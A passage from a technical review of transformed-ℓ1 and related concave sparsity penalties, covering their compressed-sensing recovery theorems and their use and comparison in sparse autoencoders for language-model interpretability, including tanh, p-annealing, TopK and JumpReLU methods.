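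The value of a can greatly affect whether TL1 recovers an individual vector. In the three-entry example, TL1 lacks the property of order 1 whatever the value of a, yet it recovers (0, c, 0) whenever a is less than c. A uniform guarantee must also cover arbitrarily small c, so it does not reflect these recoveries.

### The restricted isometry property

Because the null space property is so hard to check, most theorems use a stronger condition that researchers can prove for random matrices. The restricted isometry constant of order k, written δ_k, is the smallest δ for which

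(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

holds for every x with at most k non-zero entries. A matrix has the restricted isometry property (RIP) of order k if δ_k is below 1. It then nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse vector, and the smaller the constant, the better it does so.

Order 2s matters because the difference of two vectors with s non-zero entries can have up to 2s non-zero entries. If δ_2s is below 1, A maps such a difference to zero only if the two vectors are equal. Different vectors with s non-zero entries therefore have different measurements, and the sparsest solution is the true vector. Computing the constant for a particular matrix is NP-hard too, but Gaussian random matrices have a small constant with high probability if M is large enough.

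### The TLp theorem

Li and colleagues prove that if δ_2s is below a bound that depends on a and p, the global minimiser of TLp, applied to suitably rescaled measurements, is the sparsest solution. To find the bound, solve

pη^(2/p) + 2η = (2 − p)·((a+1)/a)^(p/(2−p))

for its one positive solution η. The bound is then 1/(1 + pη^(2/p − 1)), which for p = 1 simplifies to 1/√(1 + (a+1)/a).

| p | a → ∞ | a = 1 | a = 0.1 |
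|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.577 | 0.289 |
| 0.7 | 0.799 | 0.696 | 0.428 |
| 0.5 | 0.858 | 0.779 | 0.548 |

A higher bound is easier to meet. Lowering p loosens the condition and lowering a tightens it, although both bring TLp closer to the ℓ0 count. With p = 0.5 and a = 0.1, TLp is much closer to the count than ℓ1 is, but its condition is stricter than ℓ1's, which has a bound of 0.707.

The values for a → ∞ are the bounds already proved for ℓp. These are sharp, so a theorem with a higher bound would be false for some matrices. For TL1, the new bound clearly improves on earlier work. *Stochastic Collocation Methods via Minimization of Transformed L1 Penalty* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2018) requires δ_2s to be below 1/(1 + √2(a+1)/a), which tends to 0.414 as a → ∞ and equals 0.261 for a = 1 and 0.060 for a = 0.1. Zhang and Xin's original condition involves sets of more than ((a+1)/a)²·s columns,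 which is 4s for a = 1 and 121s for a = 0.1.

Taken at face value, a stricter condition requires more measurements. For one common class of random matrices, Guo and colleagues quote a sufficient number of measurements that grows as 1/δ², where δ is the constant to be reached. By that formula, TL1 with a = 0.1 needs six times as many measurements as ℓ1.

The null space argument shows that these extra measurements are unnecessary. If δ_2s is below 0.707, ℓ1 recovers every vector with s non-zero entries. The measurement matrix therefore satisfies the null space property for ℓ1, and so also for TL1 at every a. The same reasoning works for smaller p, so without noise the values in the a → ∞ column are sufficient for every a, and no rescaling is needed. The condition gets stricter as a falls because of how the proof works, not because recovery gets harder. Zhang and Xin say much the same about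 their own condition, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates can't show TL1 to be better than ℓ1.

### How the proof works

The proof by Li and colleagues has four main steps:

1. Let v be the difference between the TLp minimiser and the sparsest solution, so that Av = 0. Since the minimiser has the lowest penalty, the s largest entries of v have at least as large a penalty as all the others together.
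2. Replace TLp by ℓp on both sides. The rescaling ensures that the other entries are at most 1 in size, where ρ(t) is at least t^p. For the s largest entries, ρ(t) is at most ((a+1)/a)t^p. The comparison therefore still holds for ℓp if the side with the s largest entries is multiplied by (a+1)/a.
3. Write the part of v outside its s largest entries as a weighted average of vectors with at most s non-zero entries each, and limit how long these pieces can be on average.
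4. Combine each piece with the s largest entries. The result has at most 2s non-zero entries, so the RIP limits how much A can change its length. But Av = 0 means that the contributions of the large entries and of the rest cancel exactly. If δ_2s is below the bound, this is possible only if v is zero.

The condition is strict for small a because step 2 uses the factor (a+1)/a, which is 2 for a = 1 and 11 for a = 0.1. This factor is accurate only for tiny entries, but the proof applies it to the largest ones. The null space argument avoids the factor by comparing ρ(t)/t^p inside and outside S.

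### The rescaling

The theorem requires rescaling y, which raises the effective a. If the known solution has k non-zero entries, the largest of size 1, then by the formula of Li and colleagues the effective a is at least (a+1)k − 1 in the original units.

Choosing a smaller a does not avoid this, since the effective value of a never falls below k − 1. With k = 24 non-zero entries and a = 1, it is 47. At that value, TL1 gives an entry of 0.1 a penalty of 0.102, compared with 0.1 under ℓ1 and 0.18 under TL1 with a = 1. Over the range of entry sizes in the known solution, the rescaled penalty differs from a multiple of ℓ1 by at most a fraction 1/((a+1)k), or about 2% here.

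### Noise and vectors that are only nearly sparse

With noise, the constraint becomes ‖Ax − y‖ ≤ ε. Under the same condition on δ_2s, Li and colleagues prove that the TLp solution, scaled back to the original units, is within Cε of the sparsest vector that meets this constraint. For p = 1 and δ_2s = 0.2, their formula for C gives 4.3 as a goes to infinity, 7.5 for a = 1 and 79 for a = 0.1. The null space argument doesn't cover noise, but the large constant for a = 0.1 comes partly from the same factor (a+1)/a, so that constant is probably too pessimistic as well.

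The theorem requires x to be exactly sparse. Guo and colleagues also state a result for vectors that aren't, which bounds the error by a multiple of the TL1 penalty of all but the s largest entries. This can't be right as stated for vectors with large entries, because the TL1 penalty of N entries never exceeds (a+1)N. A TL1 minimiser has at most M non-zero entries, so if x has more than M, the error grows without limit as x is scaled up. The result would need to restrict the size of the entries, as rescaling does.

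### Comparing the condition with the experiments

The experiments with Gaussian matrices are far outside the range of the theorem. By standard random-matrix theory, a typical set of 2s columns from a Gaussian matrix has a constant of about 2r/(1 + r²), with r = √(2s/M), even after the best rescaling of A. For M = 64 and s = 24, this gives 0.99. The constant stays below 0.707 only up to s = 5, and δ_2s depends on the worst set of columns, so the true limit is even lower. Yet in the shape sweeps, IRLSTLp recovered about 79% of vectors with 24 non-zero entries at the better relaxation degree.

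Coherence, the largest absolute cosine between two different columns, can quickly show that the theorem does not apply. The constant δ_2 equals the coherence when all columns have length 1 and is at least the coherence otherwise. Since δ_2s is at least δ_2, a matrix with a coherence of 0.9 fails every condition in the table, even for s = 1.

High coherence does not always make recovery hard. Li and colleagues tested 64×256 Gaussian matrices in which every pair of columns had the same correlation, set to 0, 0.4 or 0.8. The correlation hardly affected any of the four methods. TLp, TL1 and ℓp performed about equally well, and ℓ1−ℓ2, the ℓ1 norm minus the Euclidean norm, did worst. Zhang and Xin had earlier found the same pattern with 64×1024 matrices, though they did not test TLp.

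The correlation has little effect because all columns of such a matrix share one common component. Projecting y and the columns onto the subspace orthogonal to that component leaves an ordinary Gaussian problem with one fewer measurement. More generally, multiplying A and y by the same invertible matrix can change the coherence and RIP constants a lot, but it does not change the null space of A.

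### Tests on over-sampled cosine matrices

Over-sampled cosine matrices have a kind of coherence that is harder to remove. Column i is

cos(2π(i−1)ω/F)/√M,

where ω is a vector of M random numbers between 0 and 1 and the cosine applies to each of them separately. Raising F makes neighbouring columns more alike. The expected cosine between the first two columns is 0 for F = 2, about 0.90 for F = 4 and 0.998 for F = 10. The theorem therefore can't apply for F of 4 or more at any of the shapes tested.

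Li and colleagues compared the same four methods on 100×1500 matrices with F from 2 to 16 and 14 to 32 non-zero entries. At low coherence, TL1 and ℓ1−ℓ2 recovered fewer vectors than the other methods, including TLp. At high coherence, ℓp with p = 0.5 almost always failed, and TLp did better.

ℓp minimization probably fails at high coherence because the algorithm doesn't find the global minimum. For any matrix, the null space constant of ℓp never rises as p falls, so the uniform guarantee for p = 0.5 is at least as good as for p = 1. But in Zhang and Xin's tests on matrices of this kind, an ℓp algorithm did worse than plain ℓ1 for F = 6 and F = 10. Unlike ℓ1 minimization, the ℓp algorithm can get stuck in a poor local minimum.

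The comparison favours TLp, because Li and colleagues tried p = 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 at each F and reported only the best result, while the other methods had one fixed setting each. Choosing the best of four raises the reported rate even if p makes no difference. If all four had a true success rate of 80%, the best of four independent sets of 100 trials would average about 84%. At p = 0.99, TLp is also nearly the same penalty as TL1, since both used a = 5.

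That value of a may also have put TL1 at a disadvantage. With a = 1, the best value in the earlier sweeps, Zhang and Xin found that TL1 ranked near the top at every F from 2 to 20. Their test vectors had non-zero entries at least 2F positions apart, because vectors whose non-zero entries are closer together are harder to recover from such matrices. Li and colleagues mention no such spacing, so the success rates in the two papers aren't directly comparable.

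No single p was best at every coherence, so tuning p for a given matrix may improve recovery. At low coherence, the tuning can be rough. With 100×1000 matrices and F = 2, TLp recovered nearly every vector for any p between 0.7 and 0.9 and any a from 1 to 5, while ℓ1−ℓ2 recovered 57%. A fairer test would also tune p for the plain ℓp penalty, whose algorithm was about 3.6 to 7.1 times as fast in the 100×1500 tests.

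### Assumptions of the TLp theorem

The recovery theorem of Li and colleagues makes the following assumptions:

1. **Known dictionary.** A is given and is the same for every measurement vector y.
2. **Linearity.** Apart from noise, y is exactly Ax.
3. **Exact sparsity.** x has at most s non-zero entries, and all its other entries are exactly zero.
4. **Bounded noise.** The length of the noise is at most ε, and ε is known.
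5. **Restricted isometry.** The constant δ_2s of A is below the bound for the chosen a and p.
6. **Rescaling.** Someone has divided y by a constant large enough that a known solution has a penalty of at most 1.
7. **Global minimisation.** The optimiser finds the global minimum of the penalty among all vectors that fit y to within the noise.

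## Non-convex penalties in sparse autoencoders

An SAE violates at least two of these assumptions. It has to learn its dictionary, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach the global minimum. Sparse coding adjusts the code of each input separately, but an SAE computes every code with the same encoder weights W and offsets c. The penalty can therefore lower a feature value on one input only by changing W or c, which also affect the codes of other inputs.

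### How the penalty reaches the encoder

For one feature, let u be the input to the ReLU, x = ReLU(u) the feature value, d the feature's column in the dictionary, and r = y − ŷ the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. When u is positive, the derivative of the loss with respect to u is

λρ′(x) − 2 d·r.

Gradient descent raises the feature value if 2 d·r exceeds λρ′(x), that is, if enough of the remaining error lies along d. Otherwise it lowers the value. When u is negative, the derivative is zero. Training therefore depends on the slope of the penalty, which the next table gives at five feature values.

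| Penalty | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓp, p = 0.5 (square root) | 50 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| ℓp, p = 0.2 | 317 | 8.0 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| TL1, a = 0.2 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| tanh(x) | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.00000001 |

For p below 1, the penalty's slope is infinite at zero. This did no harm in the one-coefficient problem, where the threshold function compares totals and jumps over the steep part, but gradient descent has to go through it. If u varies smoothly around zero from one input to the next, the average slope over inputs is finite, but the average squared slope involves the integral of x^(2p−2) near zero, which is infinite when p is ½ or less. The gradient from a batch is then very noisy because it depends heavily on whether any feature value is extremely close to zero. TLp has the same problem because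 it is nearly proportional to t^p for small t.

The Adam optimiser, a common choice for SAEs, divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its gradients. This stops a huge gradient from causing a huge step, but it also shrinks the steps that follow. With the usual settings, one gradient a hundred times the normal size keeps that parameter's steps below half their normal size for about a thousand updates.

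TL1 has a finite slope at zero, so its gradients stay bounded, but a small a causes a milder version of the same noise. If a feature's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of TL1's total gradient comes from values below the magnitude at which the penalty equals 1/2. This magnitude is 0.083 for a = 0.1 and 0.0098 for a = 0.01, so fewer inputs supply that half of the gradient as TL1 approaches the ℓ0 count.

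A feature whose u is negative on every input is called dead, and it gets no gradient whatever the penalty. Its encoder weights get none because the ReLU is flat there, and its column d gets none because the feature's value of zero removes d from the reconstruction. *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes from Anthropic, attributes a large cluster of almost-dead features in Anthropic's wide SAEs to the ℓ1 penalty killing features before they learn a useful direction.

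Concave penalties make it harder than ℓ1 does for a feature to grow when it is just starting to become useful. With λ = 0.1, a feature value of 0.01 can grow under ℓ1 if d·r is above 0.05. The threshold is 0.25 under the square-root penalty and 0.27 under TL1 with a = 0.2. A smaller λ would lower these thresholds, but it would also weaken the push toward zero on larger values.

### Rescaling the decoder

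Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* that shrinking the feature values and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate, a rescaling trick known from ℓ1, can make any smooth penalty arbitrarily small.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) describes an alternative to fixing the length of every column at 1, which is to multiply each feature value in the ℓ1 penalty by the length of its column. Halving a feature value and doubling its column then leaves both the reconstruction and the penalty unchanged.

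With a concave penalty, this remedy can fail if the column's length multiplies ρ(x), because the SAE can then lower the penalty by rescaling in the opposite direction, toward huge feature values and tiny columns. Under TL1 with a = 0.1, a feature value of 1 with a column of length 1 has a penalty of 1. A value of 10 with a column of length 0.1 makes the same contribution to the reconstruction, but its penalty is only 0.11. The length has to go inside the penalty, as ρ(x‖d‖), so that the two changes cancel.

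Lu and colleagues instead add the squared size of the decoder weights to the loss, which changes the shape of the penalty. Suppose a feature contributes an amount s to the reconstruction of one input, as a feature value s/w times a column of length w. With an ℓ1 penalty, its cost is

λ₁s/w + λ₂w².

The minimum of this over w is proportional to s^(2/3), so the ℓ1 penalty becomes an ℓp penalty with p = 2/3 on the feature's contribution.

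This helps explain a result that Lu and colleagues prove for a simplified SAE with d dimensions, where the directions are known and orthogonal and only their lengths are learned. For every concave penalty, including ℓ1, there are inputs for which the loss has 2^d local minima. Convexity was the main reason to prefer ℓ1 when the dictionary was known. When an SAE learns its dictionary, the loss is not convex under any of these penalties, so the question is how much harder a concave penalty makes a problem that already has local minima.

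### The square-root penalty

Most experiments on how a penalty's shape affects an SAE date from 2024, when the standard SAE had a ReLU encoder and an ℓ1 penalty. Researchers have since largely moved on to methods that set a threshold or fix the number of active features, so these results have little relevance to current practice. They are still the main evidence on the effect of penalty shape.

One informal experiment replaced ℓ1 with the sum of square roots in SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small language model from the research group EleutherAI. The SAEs were trained on layer 3 activation vectors from 400 million tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) and had four times as many directions as the vectors had dimensions. Inspecting individual features motivated the change. One feature responded almost only to apostrophes at its highest values but also had many weak activations on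 unrelated tokens. Weak activations were not pure noise, however, since deleting the weakest values of an ℓ1 SAE until half of the active features were gone raised the language model's prediction loss by about 0.08 compared with using the full SAE reconstructions, which were already imperfect.

For a given L0, the square-root SAEs usually preserved the model's predictions better than the ℓ1 SAEs, but they did worse below about 15 active features. The reconstructions improved most in length, which suggests less shrinkage, but their direction improved too. The median active feature value rose from 0.28 to 0.43.

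Taking the square root twice, which is ℓp with p = 0.25, did worse than taking it once. The experiment doesn't show why, but as p falls, the gradient gets noisier and the penalty pushes harder on weak feature values. The square-root SAEs also had more features that fired on fewer than 1 in 100,000 tokens, and these features may be dying.

At equal λ, the square root penalty is larger than ℓ1 for values below 1, but its slope is larger only for values below 0.25. Rescaling the values inside the root doesn't usefully move the 0.25 threshold, because it has the same effect as changing λ. For example, √(0.1x) is about 0.32√x, which is equivalent to using a smaller λ. A penalty needs a second shape parameter, such as the a in TLp, to set the size at which the push toward zero weakens without also changing the curve's steepness near zero.

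### The tanh penalty and features that fire very often

Anthropic tried a penalty that levels off much faster:

(A/B) tanh(Bx).

The penalty's slope at zero is A, the same as for ℓ1 with weight A, so it treats a barely active feature as ℓ1 does. The slope then falls quickly, to about A/5,500 at x = 5/B. The team wanted to keep ℓ1's effect on marginal features without shrinking strong ones.

The tanh SAEs did better on the usual measures, keeping more of the language model's performance at the same L0, often by a wide margin. But their features were much harder to interpret, which Anthropic traced to features that fire very often. The tanh SAEs had many more of these than SAEs trained with ℓ1, and the most frequent were active on over 10% of inputs. Anthropic tried a wide range of values for A and B and several small changes to the architecture, but none helped. The note doesn't give the model,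 layer, dictionary size or any success figures, so readers can't check how large these effects were.

One theory in the note is that ℓ1 works partly because it penalises features on inputs where they are strongly active. In the simplest version, frequent features remain under a tanh penalty because it puts too little total pressure on them towards lower values. Anthropic points out that a strong enough tanh penalty should then remove them, but it didn't.

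An explanation based on penalties fits the observation better. The table shows how much two features, one with a value of 10 and the other with a value of 0.5, add to the average penalty when each is active on 20% of inputs.

| Penalty | Feature value 10 | Feature value 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| tanh(x) | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| ℓ0 count | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The ℓ1 penalty is 20 times as large for the strong feature as for the weak one. The tanh penalty is only about twice as large, although the strong feature can remove up to 400 times as much squared error. Making the tanh penalty stronger would therefore remove the weak feature long before the strong one. The slope of the tanh penalty supports the same conclusion, since at a value of 10 it stays close to zero even if A increases a thousandfold.

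A feature that is strong on a fifth of all inputs adds 0.2 to L0, and the count doesn't penalize it any further. By this account, a penalty closer to the count would have the same weakness as tanh, so frequent features are not evidence that tanh approximates the count badly.

Later evidence from Anthropic makes the tanh penalty look somewhat better. The team compared ℓ1 SAEs with gated and TopK SAEs, which reduce shrinkage by other means, and concluded that frequent features are a common result of reducing shrinkage. In a TopK SAE with 100 active features per input, dozens of features fired on more than a tenth of all tokens and seemed mostly uninterpretable. With 20 active features and a dictionary of 256,000 directions on an 18-layer model, the most frequent features did not seem to be a problem. When the team scored 100 features without knowing which SAE they came from, the methods looked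 about equally interpretable.

Anthropic suggests that the tanh penalty may have been less harmful than it first seemed, at least for large dictionaries and low L0. The team inferred this from other methods and did not train new tanh SAEs. Which SAE has more frequently firing features also depends on the threshold. At almost the same L0, the gated SAE had 4,998 features that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens, compared with 360 for the ℓ1 SAE. Above 1%, the gated SAE had 8 and the ℓ1 SAE had 13.

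### TL1 in a sparse autoencoder

Another informal experiment used the penalty

x/(x + 0.2)

as a differentiable approximation of the count. This is TL1 with a = 0.2, divided by 1.2, and the constant factor only changes λ. The experiment therefore tested a member of the TLp family in an SAE, though not under that name.

It used activation vectors from layer 1 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and about 300 million tokens. The baseline was an existing ℓ1 SAE for the same model, with the same number of directions and the same learning rate. The loss also included a term for rarely active features. For a feature that fires on a fraction f of tokens, it adds an amount proportional to

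ReLU(log₁₀(0.00001) − log₁₀(f)).

This term is zero for features that fire on at least 1 in 100,000 tokens and grows as a feature becomes rarer. With a ReLU encoder, such a term can rescue only features that still fire occasionally, because a completely dead feature gets no gradient from it either.

Of five SAEs with different λ, three had both a lower L0 and a lower squared error than the baseline. One of them had 6% fewer active features and 30% less error. The new SAEs also had far fewer dead features.

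Two further runs help to separate the effects of the two changes:

- With TL1 but no term for rare features, at least half of the features often died, and the error was several times as high. An ℓ1 penalty alone gave similar results.
- With the term for rare features but ℓ1 instead of TL1, the error was about the same as in the main runs, but L0 was about twice as high.

The extra term kept the features alive, and TL1 seems to have roughly halved the number of active features at a given error. This is a better test of the penalty than the comparison with the baseline, because the baseline differed in several ways. However, the evidence comes from a few runs without published figures, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on a larger model.

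Frequent features also appeared here. One SAE had seven that fired on more than 20% of tokens, while the ℓ1 baseline had none. Nearly the same features appeared at every λ. Several had a plausible meaning. One fired on the first few positions in a text, another on the last position, and others on short prepositions or on text just after a line break. Some probably mixed several meanings, so it remains unclear whether frequent features under TL1 are useful.

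The learned directions resembled those of the ℓ1 baseline about as closely as two of the new SAEs resembled each other. This suggests TL1 changed the number of active features more than it changed the learned directions.

TL1 depends on the scale of the entries, so using a = 0.2 on a layer with larger or smaller activations would require rescaling the activations or choosing a new a.

No published SAE appears to use TLp with p below 1 and a finite a. Existing experiments use either TL1, which is TLp with p = 1, or ℓp, which is the limit of TLp for large a.

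### TL1 on network weights

TL1 had already been used to make neural networks smaller. *Transformed ℓ1 Regularization for Learning Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2019) applies it to a network's weights to remove redundant connections. The paper combines TL1 with a group penalty, which acts on all the weights of a neuron together and removes whole neurons.

A weight is the same for every input, so setting it to zero permanently removes a connection. A feature value, by contrast, should be zero on most inputs and positive on a few. A dictionary with 16,000 directions and 80 active features per input may need all of its directions, even though 99.5% of its feature values are zero on each input.

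The optimisation also differs. The 2019 method uses a stochastic proximal gradient algorithm, which can set a weight exactly to zero by applying the threshold function after a gradient step. An SAE can't zero feature values this way because the encoder recomputes them for every input, so the threshold function would have to be part of the encoder. Success in pruning weights with TL1 is therefore little evidence that TL1 will find good features.

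### The logarithmic penalty

Lu and colleagues used the penalty log(|x| + ε), where ε is a small constant, as one of several baselines for a new type of autoencoder. They adjusted the penalty weights so that the reconstruction errors were roughly equal, then compared the average number of active features.

| Data | ℓ1: error | ℓ1: active | Log: error | Log: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia activations | 46.2 | 38.2 | 45.1 | 58.2 |
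| Embeddings of Yelp reviews | 0.224 | 61.9 | 0.230 | 56.0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10.4 | 19.1 | 9.84 | 18.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 8.69 | 19.0 | 8.95 | 17.8 |

The log penalty gave slightly sparser codes on the images and the review embeddings. On language model activations, the case closest to normal SAE use, its codes had about 50% more active features and only 2% lower error.

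This is weak evidence against the log penalty. The SAEs for Pythia had 300 directions for activation vectors with 512 dimensions, whereas SAEs for interpretability normally have many more directions than dimensions. So few directions are usually linearly independent, and when they are, each reconstruction has only one possible code. The penalty can still make codes sparser by allowing more reconstruction error, but it can't select the sparsest of several codes for the same reconstruction, which is where concave penalties have their advantage.

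The results also depend on the penalty weights λ, which were 0.32 for ℓ1 and 0.01 for the log penalty on the Pythia activations. The gradient of the log penalty is about 0.01/x, so it pushes feature values toward zero more strongly than ℓ1 does only when they are below about 0.03. A larger λ for the log penalty would probably have reduced the number of active features but increased the error. One setting per method isn't enough to determine which penalty has the better trade-off.

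The log penalty's one clear effect on MNIST was to split the entries into two distinct groups by size. Under ℓ1, the sizes ran continuously from tiny to large, with no obvious place to separate active entries from inactive ones. Lu and colleagues count active features by placing a cutoff between two such groups, so their ℓ1 counts on this kind of data are less reliable.

### Tests on board games

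Researchers have no agreed list of a language model's true features, so some turned to models that play board games. Such a model receives only a list of moves, but its activations contain information about the board position, which researchers can compute exactly.

One informal comparison tested several ways of making SAE codes sparse, using a replica of OthelloGPT, which predicts legal moves in the game Othello. The SAEs were trained on layer 3 using 100,000 games. A feature counted as a good detector of a particular square's state (empty, player's own piece or enemy piece) if its area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of classification, was above 0.9. There were 180 combinations of square and state to detect. The table shows the best SAE for each method.

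| Method | Good detectors |
|---|---|
| No sparsity method | 1 |
| Penalty on the squared sum divided by the sum of squares | 21 |
| Penalty on everything outside the k largest values | 28 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 29 |
| TopK | 34 |
| Smooth step function as an approximation of the count | 38 |
| Cutoff that adapts to each input | 43 |
| TopK that shrinks the other values instead of removing them | 45 |

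The SAE trained with the smooth approximation of the ℓ0 count had nine more detectors than the one trained with ℓ1. But an earlier ℓ1 SAE with the same design had 33, so two ℓ1 runs can differ by four. The best SAE with the smooth penalty was also not sparse in the usual sense, because about a third of its feature values were above 1. The comparison used the best detectors regardless of L0, after a search guided partly by intuition, so it is more useful as a source of ideas to test than as a ranking.

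Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) ran a larger study, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, with one model for chess and one for Othello, each with eight layers and 512 dimensions. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the activations after layer 6, with dictionaries of 4,096 or 8,192 directions.

Their main measure, coverage, uses a list of properties such as "there is a knight on f3". Each property's score is the highest F1 that any single feature achieves in detecting it, and coverage is the average of these scores. F1 is 1 if the feature is active exactly when the property holds. A second measure, board reconstruction, tests how well a set of reliable features together recovers the whole position.

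### p-annealing

The new training method in this study, p-annealing, applies continuation to an SAE. The penalty is the sum of x^p, where p stays at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then falls linearly to 0.2 by the end of training. With 300 million tokens in batches of 8,192, the run takes about 36,600 steps, so a little over a quarter of it is ordinary ℓ1 training. In early experiments, starting with a low p made training more likely to get stuck in local optima.

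Changing p also changes the size of the penalty, so Karvonen and colleagues adjust λ at every step:

new λ = old λ × (sum of x^p with the old p) / (sum of x^p with the new p).

The sums are over the feature values in the most recent batches. This keeps the total penalty about the same whenever p changes. Without this adjustment, a λ suited to the end of training was far too weak at the beginning, and the results were worse than with a constant p.

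Keeping the total constant doesn't keep the push constant. If most active values are close to some typical size v, the adjusted penalty has a slope of

λ₁ p (x/v)^(p−1),

where λ₁ is the weight at the start. At x = v the slope is pλ₁, so by the end of training a typical feature feels a fifth of the original push. The push is stronger than at the start only for values below about 13% of v. The method therefore spends its first phase deciding roughly which features should be active, and its later phase removing weak activations while letting the strong ones grow back.

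The p-annealed SAEs consistently did better than ℓ1 SAEs on coverage and on the usual comparison of L0 with the quality of the model's predictions. They had about the same coverage as gated SAEs and reduced shrinkage by a similar amount. Gated SAEs preserved the chess model's predictions better in some cases, but they need 50% more computation per forward pass.

All of these methods were far from finding every property on the list. The best SAE coverage was 0.48 for chess and 0.52 for Othello, while linear probes, which learn a separate direction for each property from labelled examples, reached 0.98 and 0.99. The activations therefore contained the information, but many properties had no single SAE feature that matched them.

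### Later tests of p-annealing

Results on language models were less favourable. *SAEBench* (2025) compares seven types of SAE, including p-annealing, on eight measures. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the suite has 252 SAEs, trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 directions.

*SAEBench* ranks p-annealing sixth among the SAE types at fewer than 100 active features, ahead only of the plain ReLU SAE with an ℓ1 penalty. Between 100 and 500 active features, these two still lag, while most of the others perform about equally well. P-annealing consistently beats the gated SAE on absorption, a fault in which a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over some of its inputs. The gated SAE again does better at preserving the model's predictions.

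The bottom two methods rank in the same order as in the board-game results, with p-annealing ahead of ℓ1. P-annealing may trail the other methods because it still uses a ReLU encoder, which can only approximate the codes that a concave penalty favours.

Dead features are another weakness. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that with p-annealing on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, only about 73% of 4,096 features stayed alive. Keeping each feature's encoder and decoder directions aligned brought the share of dead features close to zero at every sparsity level tested, across three random seeds. Preventing dead features is therefore partly a separate problem from choosing the penalty. Similarly, in the GPT-2 experiment, TL1 worked well only with an extra term to keep features alive.

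By 2026, smooth concave penalties had become peripheral in SAE research. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) describes JumpReLU and BatchTopK as the state of the art, and neither uses such a penalty. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that JumpReLU trains directly on the ℓ0 count.

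## Choosing a penalty, a threshold or a fixed count

TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, the methods that displaced smooth penalties, act in the encoder.

### Fixing the count

A TopK encoder computes

x = TopK(W(y − b)),

where k is the number of entries it keeps. The loss has no sparsity penalty.

Gao and colleagues' first argument against ℓ1 is that it shrinks feature activations. When they refitted the sizes of the active features, the sizes mostly increased in ReLU SAEs trained with ℓ1, but changed less and in no consistent direction in TopK SAEs. As in the gated-SAE experiments, refitting closed only part of the gap in error, so shrinkage is probably not the only problem with ℓ1.

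They also object that λ sets L0 only indirectly, so reaching a given L0 takes trial and error, and that ℓ1 leaves many weak activations. When they described features by simple token patterns, the patterns covered a share of a feature's activations over 1.5 times as large for TopK as for ReLU, with slightly lower precision. TopK also had lower error than ReLU at the same L0, and the gap grew with dictionary size.

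A concave penalty reduces shrinkage, but λ still needs tuning. TopK can leave many features dead, up to 90% in some of Gao and colleagues' runs. They reduced this by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. With both changes, only 7% of the features in their largest SAE were dead.

TopK gives a simple input as many features as a complicated one. Gao and colleagues think this is probably suboptimal and would rather limit the average number per input. BatchTopK does that by keeping the bk largest values in a batch of b inputs. With four inputs and k = 2, it keeps eight values, perhaps five from one input and one from another. After training, an input's code shouldn't depend on which other inputs are in the batch. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes the usual solution, which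 is to replace the batch rule with one fixed threshold for all features. This is a hard threshold, like the one that results from penalizing the ℓ0 count.

### Learning a threshold for each feature

JumpReLU gives every feature its own threshold θ. If u is the input to the nonlinearity, the feature value is

x = u if u > θ, and x = 0 otherwise.

The original version adds λ times the count to the squared error. A single input gives no useful gradient for θ, but the average over many inputs changes smoothly with θ. If θ rises by a small amount δ, the feature value drops from about θ to 0 on inputs where u is between θ and θ + δ. The share of these inputs is δ times the density of u at θ. Training estimates this density by counting the inputs in a window of width ε around θ and dividing by ε. Each input in the window contributes −1/ε to the slope of the count with respect to θ and −θ/ε to the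 slope of the feature value, while inputs outside the window contribute nothing.

A narrow window catches few inputs, so the estimate is noisy, while a wide one includes inputs that a small change in θ would not affect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a width of 0.001 and batches of 2,048. If u has a density of 0.05 near the threshold, a feature gets a signal in only about one batch in ten.

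According to *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the major drawback of JumpReLU's penalty is that reaching a particular L0 takes a lot of tuning. This is less of a problem now. The JumpReLU SAEs in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* are trained with a target L0 of 80 or 160, and *SynthSAEBench* uses a controller that adjusts λ during training until L0 reaches the target. The controller also works for ℓ1, and nothing seems to prevent its use with a concave penalty.

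### A JumpReLU encoder with a tanh penalty

In January 2025, Anthropic published a training recipe that combines a JumpReLU encoder with the tanh penalty it had earlier tried on its own. For activation vectors with n dimensions, the recipe is:

1. Multiply all activation vectors by one constant so that their average length is √n. This is meant to give λ the same meaning across models of different sizes.
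2. Start the encoder as a scaled-down transpose of the decoder, and choose the encoder offsets so that about 10,000 features are active on each input. Anthropic thinks these offsets are important for avoiding dead features.
3. Use JumpReLU with a learned threshold for each feature, starting at about 1.1, and a window of width 2.
4. Minimise ‖y − ŷ‖² plus λ times the sum of tanh(4xᵢ‖dᵢ‖), where dᵢ is the feature's column in the dictionary. Add a very small cost for each inactive feature, which helps to bring dead features back.
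5. Raise λ in a straight line from 0 to about 20 over the whole of training.
6. Afterwards, rescale the columns to length 1 and adjust the encoder to compensate.

The column length is inside the tanh so that rescaling can't lower the loss.

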